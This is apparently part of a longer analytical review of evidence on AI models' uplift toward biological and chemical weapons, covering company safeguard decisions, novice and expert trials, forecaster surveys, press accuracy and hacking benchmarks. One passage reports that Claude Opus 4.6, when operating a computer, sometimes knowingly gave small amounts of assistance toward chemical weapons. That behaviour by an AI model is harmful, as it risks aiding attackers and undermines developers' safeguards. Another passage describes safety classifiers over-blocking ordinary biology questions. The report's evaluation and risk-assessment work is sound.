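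In 2025 Anthropic required "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The higher threshold, for ASL-4, was the ability to substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources.

Anthropic explained in May 2025 that its policy requires the stronger ASL-3 safeguards if a model has reached the threshold, and also if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. An announcement of ASL-3 safeguards therefore doesn't show on its own whether a model is dangerous.

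Individual tests often have two cut-offs for the same reason. For one pair of computer-based virology tasks, a score below 50% counted as evidence that a model did not need ASL-3, and a score above 80% as evidence that it did. A score in between meant more testing was needed.

Anthropic measures success against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. This baseline can reveal a large change that built up in small steps, which a comparison with the previous year's chatbot might miss. But "uplift" in a company's overall judgement may then mean the gain since 2023, while a newspaper reader is likely to take it as the gain over what anyone can already get today.

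### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a document that reports a developer's tests of a new model. One of the tests was a planning trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

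According to Anthropic, the control group averaged 25% of the available marks, people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% (a 2.53-fold uplift), and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% (a 1.70-fold uplift). Every participant, with or without a model, had at least one critical failure, a mistake serious enough to make the plan fail.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8-fold or less would keep the risk acceptable and that fivefold or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53-fold was within the acceptable range, but the company judged it too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3.

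That caution was sensible because a ratio from such small groups is imprecise. If the control group's true average had been 12% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been above five; at 38%, it would have been about 1.7. Both averages are within the 13-point margin that Anthropic reported for the group, so the same experiment could have produced a ratio above both thresholds or below both.

Results on the other tests were mixed. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first virology task, just above the upper cut-off, and 72% on the second. Deloitte's specialists questioned it for three days and found substantially increased risk at some steps toward a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat human experts on 17, well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27 and slightly fewer than earlier Claude models.

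Anthropic released Opus 4 under the stronger ASL-3 safeguards and Sonnet 4 under the older ones. It wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards, and that it might remove them if further tests were reassuring. The main addition was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations as they happen and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. Anthropic also tightened its protection against theft of the model, since a thief could run it without any safeguards.

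In the coverage, doubt easily turned into established danger. *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025), from the Zimbabwean technology site Techzim, mentioned that Anthropic could not "clearly rule out" that the model would help with weapons. But it opened by saying the decision "underscores just how powerful and potentially dangerous" AI systems had become. *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model*, from the financial newswire RTTNews, kept the qualification but made it slightly too reassuring. It reported that Opus 4 had not yet demonstrated a need for such strict controls, which sounds more reassuring than saying that the need was unknown.

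OpenAI went through a similar sequence that summer. In June 2025 its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "High" level of its framework for biology. Fortune (2025) reported this as a warning that coming models "could" pose a much higher risk in the hands of people with little scientific training. Futurism wrote that they would be "advanced enough to help amateurs". It presented Heidecke's forecast that models would reach a category with extra precautions as a settled fact about what amateurs could do. OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it was acting early because it did not think it acceptable "to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs".

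In July the company put ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web, runs code and carries out multi-step tasks, in the High category. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was adding the safeguards as a precaution. *Risky Business*, from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, described the decision accurately, saying the classification meant that OpenAI believed there was "a risk" of meaningful help to novices.

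Both companies had grounds for their precautions. Claims that they had found their models could turn amateurs into weapon-makers overstated what the companies knew in 2025. It was equally wrong to argue that, because the companies had proved nothing, the safeguards were for show. Scores two and a half times as high in a planning trial are a reasonable ground for precautions, even if the groups were small.

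The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven AI companies and listed one such trial, Anthropic's. It listed none for the other six, including OpenAI.

### Novices with the models of 2025

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, tested more people on more tasks. The researchers gave biology novices eight sets of problems to solve in silico, meaning on a computer rather than in a laboratory. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Those with AI could consult several leading models from the first half of 2025, while the control group had the internet with its AI features switched off.

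The abstract reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times "more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The figure is an odds ratio, which is not quite the same thing. Odds compare right answers with wrong ones. The control group got about 5% right, which is 5 right answers for every 95 wrong ones, or odds of 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives

$$0.053 \times 4.16 \approx 0.22, \qquad \frac{0.22}{1 + 0.22} \approx 18\%$$

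which agrees with the reported accuracy of "over 17%". Accuracy therefore rose about three and a half times. With the same starting point, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 12% to 27% with AI. The effect is large by any of these measures, and here, unlike in the trials of 2023, chance is not a serious explanation. The novices with AI also still got more than four answers in five wrong.

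Some of the gap comes from the choice of questions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. The test leaves out questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, so the control group was almost certain to do badly. The comparison shows that AI helps with problems a web search can't solve, but not how much it would help with an ordinary mix of problems, some of which a web search would solve.

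AI produced no uplift on one task, a long virology exercise in which the control group averaged 58% and the group with AI 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper that the exercise was based on, and they suspect that this removed the hardest part, which was finding the right source. If so, much of the help on this task would have come from locating information, and the models added little once people had it. The result is hard to interpret, however, because part of the instructions was accidentally left out and the models refused some requests.

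Novices with AI beat human experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, including the virology test. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no help from colleagues, so the result doesn't show that novices with AI would outperform experts at work. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On one molecular biology test, models alone averaged 49%, while novices using models averaged 25%. The novices apparently overruled good advice, asked poor questions or failed to choose between conflicting answers. A company that tests only the model may therefore overestimate what its users can do today. But novices could gain much more from the same models if they learned to use them better.

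Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, those with AI averaged about 45% and the control group about 35%. A would-be attacker this overconfident would often go ahead with a bad plan.

Zhang and colleagues present the safeguards as almost useless. Their abstract says that 89.6% of participants with AI "reported little difficulty" obtaining information relevant to dual-use work. In the body of the paper, the figure refers to participants who gave no indication of difficulty, which is different from reporting that they had little. The questions also came from test sets, and many were about ordinary laboratory work, so answering them wasn't necessarily a failure of the safeguards.

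The study's design has weaknesses that a press summary would probably leave out. Only ten people answered the written questions, over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with a background in science or engineering did the computing tasks, usually one each. Some participants had experience testing language models, which most novices lack. Even so, the study is the best evidence from a desk trial that 2025 models gave beginners real uplift.

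Opinion at RAND had also shifted by December 2025, when the commentary *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion to the institute's January 2024 announcement. Both could have been right when published, since the models had changed in the meantime. Brent and McKelvey ran no new trial. They argue that safety assessments overstate the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to learn from a text, and cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage without formal training, but it involved explosives, so it is only indirect evidence about growing viruses.

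### Trials with experts

After Opus 4, the thresholds that still mattered for Anthropic's decisions concerned people who already had training. Its next planning trials asked experts with doctorates to write a step-by-step procedure for reconstructing a difficult virus. Deloitte designed the trial and the marking scheme, which listed 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 compares three models. The table adds the control group's score, calculated from the reported ratio.

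| Model | Score with the model | Score without it | Uplift | Critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 1.32-fold | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.82-fold | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 1.97-fold | 5.8 |

Anthropic had announced beforehand that an uplift of more than twofold, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures on average, would be an important signal. Opus 4.5 fell short of the first threshold by about 0.01 on the score. That margin is too small to base a judgment of the danger on, and Anthropic did not claim otherwise. The company considered both thresholds very conservative, because a single critical failure would probably ruin the procedure, and it planned further tests.

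Time also affected the ratio. Groups had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial. The extra time helped the control group, which raised the baseline and limited the ratio. With a control score of 0.34, even a perfect score would have meant an uplift of only 2.9-fold. The fall in critical failures is probably the more informative trend, although the extra days may explain some of that too.

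Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, went through a similar trial. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. Experts using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using its predecessor, Opus 4.6. If the marking was the same as before, 4.3 is below the level Anthropic had called an important signal a few months earlier.

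By then Anthropic had replaced its old levels with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers significant help to people with basic training in producing known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, covers help to more capable groups in producing new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. To test for CB-2, biologists with doctorates constructed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, and specialists looked for flaws. Anthropic reported that no participant produced a plan without critical flaws, though leading experts could consistently produce largely feasible ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, another part of the same outside summary, graders found no credible plan that depended heavily on the model's help.

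Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which indicates that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Reviewers praised its knowledge of the literature but criticised its judgement, because it tended to overcomplicate experiments and rank bad ideas alongside good ones.

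The company concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed CB-2. It conceded that, on "a very literal reading" of its own policy, this model and many others already gave "significant help" to the people in question by making them more productive. It had meant something more like constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the wording. That may well be the more sensible threshold, but a company that decides what its threshold means after seeing the results has more discretion than a fixed threshold would allow, and outsiders have good reason to watch how it uses that discretion.

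Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether any model passed the lower threshold. It applied the safeguards anyway, and explained that it may analyse a threshold in less detail once suitable protections are in place. This is a sensible use of effort, but it means that the system cards cover the question of most public interest, whether a chatbot can help a beginner make a known weapon, in less detail just as models improve.

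### A headline about chemical weapons

Anthropic's warning that Claude Opus 4.6 could be misused for chemical weapons made headlines in February 2026. The warning came from tests of the model's willingness to help. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, it sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of assistance towards chemical weapons. This is a serious fault in the safeguards for the developer to fix, but it is not evidence that the assistance would have brought anyone closer to a working weapon.

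Anthropic's overall assessment that month was much less alarming. Its *Risk Report* (2026) describes Opus 4.6 as highly knowledgeable about biology and chemistry, but rates the risk that the company's models contribute to a catastrophe with known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rates the risk for new kinds of these weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. The ratings take into account the classifiers, the vetting of users and the search for ways round the safeguards, so the overall risk can be low even if a model sometimes misbehaves in a test. A headline that the model "could be misused" was accurate, but would have misled a reader who took it to mean that Anthropic had found a large new danger.

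Little evidence about chemical weapons supported either the alarming reading or the calm one. Chemistry has nothing comparable to the planning trials in biology. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own for Opus 4 and relied on analysis by British and American government institutes. For Mythos Preview, it consulted two chemical weapons experts, whose findings resembled those of the biologists.

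### Later models in 2026

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these documents at length, thought ASL-3 was the right level for Opus 4.6. But he also argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for the next major model.

That summer, the company released one new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic (2026) says that Fable 5, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology. For a smaller model, Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged the uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons "limited", but was unsure how much the model might speed up people with existing expertise.

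The safeguards also affected ordinary users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions caused the system to hand the conversation to a weaker model. He then questioned the opposite decision, to release Claude Opus 5 without equally strict biology classifiers. Anthropic explained that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and overcomplicated tasks. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz replied that a competent user would notice and correct these habits, so a test that lets the model flounder for hours underestimates what an attacker could get from it. The objection is fair, because a safety test should measure what a model can do for a skilled user. The study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that many people do not yet have that skill.

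In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold, which covers known weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers new weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Outside reviewers had raised a similar concern about the decision on an earlier version, Mythos 5.1. They objected that Anthropic had developed no new automated tests for the higher threshold since at least late May. They also estimated that, in one design task, Anthropic had given its human comparison group two to ten times the resources it gave the model.

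With the phrase "treated as having reached", Anthropic commits to safeguards for Opus 5.5 and makes a stronger statement than it made about Opus 4 in 2025. But the phrase describes how the company handles the model, and no published planning trial has shown a beginner using any Claude model to produce a complete and workable plan for a weapon.

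## Laboratory trials and what experts predicted

A desk trial ends with a written plan. To find out whether a model helps people carry out the work, researchers have to let beginners try it in a laboratory. Few have done so, and until 2026 the published studies had ten participants or fewer. In February 2026, Active Site, a research nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, published a trial with 153 participants.

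### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Participants had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and about four in five were undergraduates. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions, and everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before learning which group they were in.

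The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other group could use search engines, videos and textbooks, and read online forums but not post to them. For this group, the organisers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries above search results.

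Participants attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was measuring tiny volumes of liquid with a pipette. The next three were the core tasks of keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The fifth was measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The organisers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody came close to making anything dangerous.

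The laboratory was fully equipped, but participants received only a goal for each task. They had to find a method themselves and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates task by task.

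| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks as their main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

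AI seems to have helped most with cell culture. The AI group's success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Its members also succeeded about six days earlier on average, a statistically significant difference. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, which was also significant. But this comparison is less trustworthy because it leaves out people who dropped out, and the two groups may have lost different kinds of people.

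Many participants got stuck before finishing a task, so the researchers also recorded how far each one had got. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, all except the final step of molecular cloning. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The results for the 21 steps are not independent, because a group that is ahead at one step will usually still be ahead at the next.

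### What a 6% completion rate can show

Only nine people in the whole trial completed the three core tasks. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

Based on pilot work, the organisers expected 18.8% of participants to finish without AI and 40.4% to finish with it, a gap wide enough to detect with 150 participants. The actual completion rate was much lower. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing, equivalent to a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, equivalent to a rise to about 17%. The main comparison could therefore easily have missed a real benefit.

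The result does make very large benefits from AI unlikely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. The organisers' original assumption does not fit the data. If the true success rate with AI had been even 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million.

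Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between participants. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of falling in that range if the model's assumptions hold. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. For completing the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

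The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned, but it is still the best single summary of the trial. AI probably gave these beginners a modest benefit. It almost certainly didn't give them a fivefold one, which Vaccaro and colleagues used as their example of a worrying effect. A modest benefit could still matter over a long project. If AI made each of three independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would be 2.7 times as likely.

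The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and they never combined the tasks into one continuous project. The cloning task was simpler than a real one, and the virus they produced is generally considered easier to make than influenza.

### Where the participants failed

The obvious explanation for the low success rates is a lack of tacit knowledge, and the original data on molecular cloning seemed to support it. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them asked for the right pieces of DNA, but only 12 completed the task. Most seemed to have known what to do but failed to do it in the lab.

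In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published a different account based on the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* reports that many of the 56 people in the AI group requested several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Others chose the wrong method. In their last attempts, only 29 used a combination that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of all 56.

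Choosing the DNA pieces is a computer task, and the models frequently gave wrong advice about it, so some of what looked like poor lab technique was the result of bad information. The 41% may overestimate how well everyone else would have done with the right pieces, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. The figure also covers only the AI group, so it isn't enough to estimate how far ahead of the internet group better advice would have put them.

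In late October, Mak and other SecureBio scientists had argued that people rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak distinguish manual techniques from expert judgement. They say a beginner can learn the techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while expert judgement takes years. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students, some still at school, compete each year to engineer living organisms.

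The Active Site trial partly supports this. The organisers had expected cell culture to be hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the beginners managed it using only the internet. But few managed the other two core tasks in eight weeks. A beginner who can learn each technique in a few weeks may still be unable to combine several of them into a working project.

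### Other laboratory studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to insert a gene into bacteria so that the bacteria would produce a harmless protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it.

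If AI made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded anyway, at least three of them would be in the AI group by chance about one time in four. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the control group, but its own counts add up to two. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so the result doesn't show what beginners can do alone.

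The pilot is more useful for what the researchers observed. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice kept giving instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The text-based model that replaced it made fewer such mistakes, but reading its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that studies like theirs should record in detail how people use a model rather than aim mainly for statistical significance. That may be good advice for a pilot, but distinguishing a modest benefit from chance requires larger samples.

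The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made a stronger claim with less published evidence. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that in the institute's internal studies "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model to help them. ("Wet lab" means hands-on work with biological or chemical samples.) Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The report doesn't give the number of participants, the success rates or the results of a comparison group. Some beginners in the Active Site trial also succeeded at hard tasks, including five who had no AI, so the AISI statement can be true even if the model provided no uplift.

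In AISI's writing task, non-experts who used AI to write a procedure for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is substantial evidence that AI helps non-experts with planning. The institute checked its scoring by testing selected procedures in a laboratory, but the 4.7 figure covers only the written procedures.

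Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AI makes non-experts "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible procedure. This treats odds as probabilities. If 20% succeeded without AI, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% with it, or 2.7 times the success rate. The article added that AISI had tested the capability in a real laboratory, which could suggest that the non-experts had done the laboratory work. The headline overstated the evidence AISI had published, because the AISI report's only figures for non-experts came from the task of writing a procedure.

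### What forecasters expected

While the trial was under way, Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future. The institute asked 77 people to predict the results before anyone knew them, as Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasters were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

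| Median prediction for all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters' predictions came closest, followed by those of the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. There were only 17 virologists, so the differences between the groups could be partly luck.

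Judging by the ratios, the virologists' main mistake seems to have been overestimating how well beginners would do without AI. They expected almost a third of beginners to finish unaided, perhaps because people who have done this work for years forget how hard it once was. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, which is close to the trial's pooled estimate. The superforecasters predicted beginners' unaided success rate much more accurately, but expected AI to double it.

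Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They defined this as an outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the results of the trial, and the median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

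The revision is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Most forecasters didn't lower their estimates, and a newspaper report saying so would be more informative than one saying the trial had cut the estimated risk by a third.

The forecasters would treat a different result as a warning. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a 2026 repeat in which 25% of people with AI and 5% of people without it finished the core tasks. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk in that case was 0.7%. They didn't expect such a result soon. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would finish in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

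The institute's earlier study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (July 2025), found the opposite kind of error. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if models acquired several new abilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which models did years earlier than the experts expected.

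In early 2025, experts thus underestimated how quickly models would improve on tests and overestimated how much those models would help a beginner in the laboratory. When forecasters raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%, they assumed that the hypothetical abilities would be useful to people who want to cause harm. The Active Site trial weakens that assumption for novices using 2025 models. The forecasters' predictions for future trials are modest, though, and may again underestimate how fast models are improving.

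### The Senate warning of July 2023

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might soon help people carry out biological attacks. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes him as saying that "a straightforward extrapolation of today's systems" to those expected "in two to three years" suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces", enabling many more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

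He was describing a risk for the period from July 2025 to July 2026. That period began while the Active Site participants were at work. They had an equipped laboratory, all the materials they needed, and some of the best models of the time with the safety classifiers off. About one in twenty completed three separate tasks with a harmless virus. The models available at the start of the period therefore did not fill in all the missing pieces for novices.

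The extrapolation about knowledge was sound and even cautious, since the first model to beat the median virologist on SecureBio's test came out seven months after the hearing. The end of the period is harder to judge because the models had improved by 2026, and the trial didn't test people with some scientific training, who would be among the "many more actors".

In July 2023, no evidence that outsiders could check supported the warning, because nobody had yet published a comparison of people working with and without a model. The warning turned out to be overstated for novices in mid-2025. The laboratory evidence doesn't settle whether it is accurate for trained people or for the models of 2026. The lack of an attack doesn't settle this either, since a substantial risk may not come to pass.

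Some press coverage made the warning easier to refute. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported that Amodei feared AI could be used to create dangerous viruses and other biological weapons "in as little as two years". The article gave only the early end of his range and replaced his claim about missing knowledge with one about creating weapons.

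### How people read the trial

Hong and colleagues summarised their results fairly. They wrote that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit. They went slightly beyond their data once, when they stated that AI "did improve" performance in cell culture. AI did improve speed, but the increase in the success rate across all participants fell just short of statistical significance.

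Active Site is also careful in its summary for general readers. It explains that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result, and claims only "some confidence" that AI had no large effect.

Other scientists mostly kept these qualifications. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, compared the trial with the study in which Zhang and colleagues found large gains for novices on computer tasks, and concluded that AI was reducing the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. But it misdescribed the 1.4-fold estimate as an improvement in progress through the steps, when the figure refers to success at a whole task. The commentary also raised a case that neither study tested, in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and pays an automated laboratory to carry it out, so that the novice's lack of manual skill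 would hardly matter.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, some people took the trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects the public, while others said it showed only that the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. The transcripts favour the second view for part of the cloning task. But they don't rule out the first view for the rest of the work, since more than half of the people who used a workable combination still failed.

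The trial's main comparison was too weak to prove that AI is useless to beginners, and the other measures lean towards a benefit. The AI group led at 21 of 22 steps, but this does not prove that AI lets beginners make viruses, because nearly everyone in both groups failed to complete the core tasks.

### Objections to the trial

Some critics argue that the trial studied the wrong people. Aum Shinrikyo's biologists had university training, and American investigators concluded that a government biodefence scientist had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. People with some training can ask a model better questions and recognise a wrong answer, so they may benefit long before beginners do. If companies wait for a trial to show large gains among novices, the danger from trained people may already be well established. But novices vastly outnumber trained biologists, so even a small gain among them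 could create more total danger.

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, replied to several such concerns in an essay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He agrees that the trial directly addressed only one danger, a novice doing laboratory work they otherwise couldn't do. He wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, because these will be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the task is to invent something new, and the work needs closer supervision. He still thinks the novice trial provides some evidence about other dangers, since models that score well in one field tend to score well in others.

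A second objection is that participants got less help from the models than they could have. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photo of an unhealthy cell culture might have helped a model diagnose the problem. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them. Over the same period, the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

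The evidence that better use would have changed the result is weak. Neither heavier use of the models nor more uploaded images predicted success in cell culture, whereas AISI reported that its heavier users did better. Neither finding shows cause and effect, because participants chose how much to use the models, and both struggling and especially determined people may ask more questions. Righetti argues that a trial measures the model and its users together, so it may understate what the model could do for someone who had learned to use it well or had tools that others had built around it. He doesn't think anyone yet knows whether such trials understate or overstate AI's real-world effect, and he would not let a trial replace other safety tests.

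The third objection, that the models are now old, has grown stronger. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and that they handle badly worded questions better. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks that involve interpreting the messy results of ordinary laboratory work, and reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. No beginners took part, so this is evidence only of the models' capability. But together with the transcripts, it is a good reason not to use the 1.4-fold estimate as a measure of what today's models can do.

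Righetti proposes a new round of trials about every six months, each covering several models. Companies would keep using quick tests for individual releases, and the trials would show how far to trust those tests. He puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. The bigger obstacle is finding people who can run such trials. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year.

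His schedule depends on companies being able to tighten a model's safeguards after release if a trial finds a problem. They can do that only with models that run on their own computers, so the results would come too late for models that people have already downloaded.

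## Tests of hacking ability

A hacking test can come much closer to the real activity than a virology exam does, because a model can carry out an attack itself, while a person still has to carry out a laboratory procedure that a chatbot describes. AI agents, which are models that run programs and act on the results, can read code, try an attack, work out why it failed and try again. A test network still differs from the network of a company with a security team.

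### Puzzles, simulated networks and real software

| Method | The model's task | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated puzzles | Find and use a weakness in one small system to reach a hidden piece of text, the "flag" | Long attacks that combine many steps |
| Simulated networks, or "cyber ranges" | Take over a network of many machines, step by step | Usually a security team that notices and responds |
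| Searches of real software | Find flaws nobody knew about, and sometimes write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of one | Reaching a machine that runs the software, and going unnoticed |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 puzzles at four levels. The easiest suit people with a technical background who know little about security, and the eight hardest require ten or more years of experience. Labels such as "apprentice" describe the tasks, so a model's high score on apprentice puzzles is not evidence that an apprentice would do better with its help.

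AISI also estimates how long each puzzle would take a human expert, then works out the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Only six of the puzzles take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The results are good evidence of rapid progress, but the test has too few long puzzles to measure how far ahead the newest models are.

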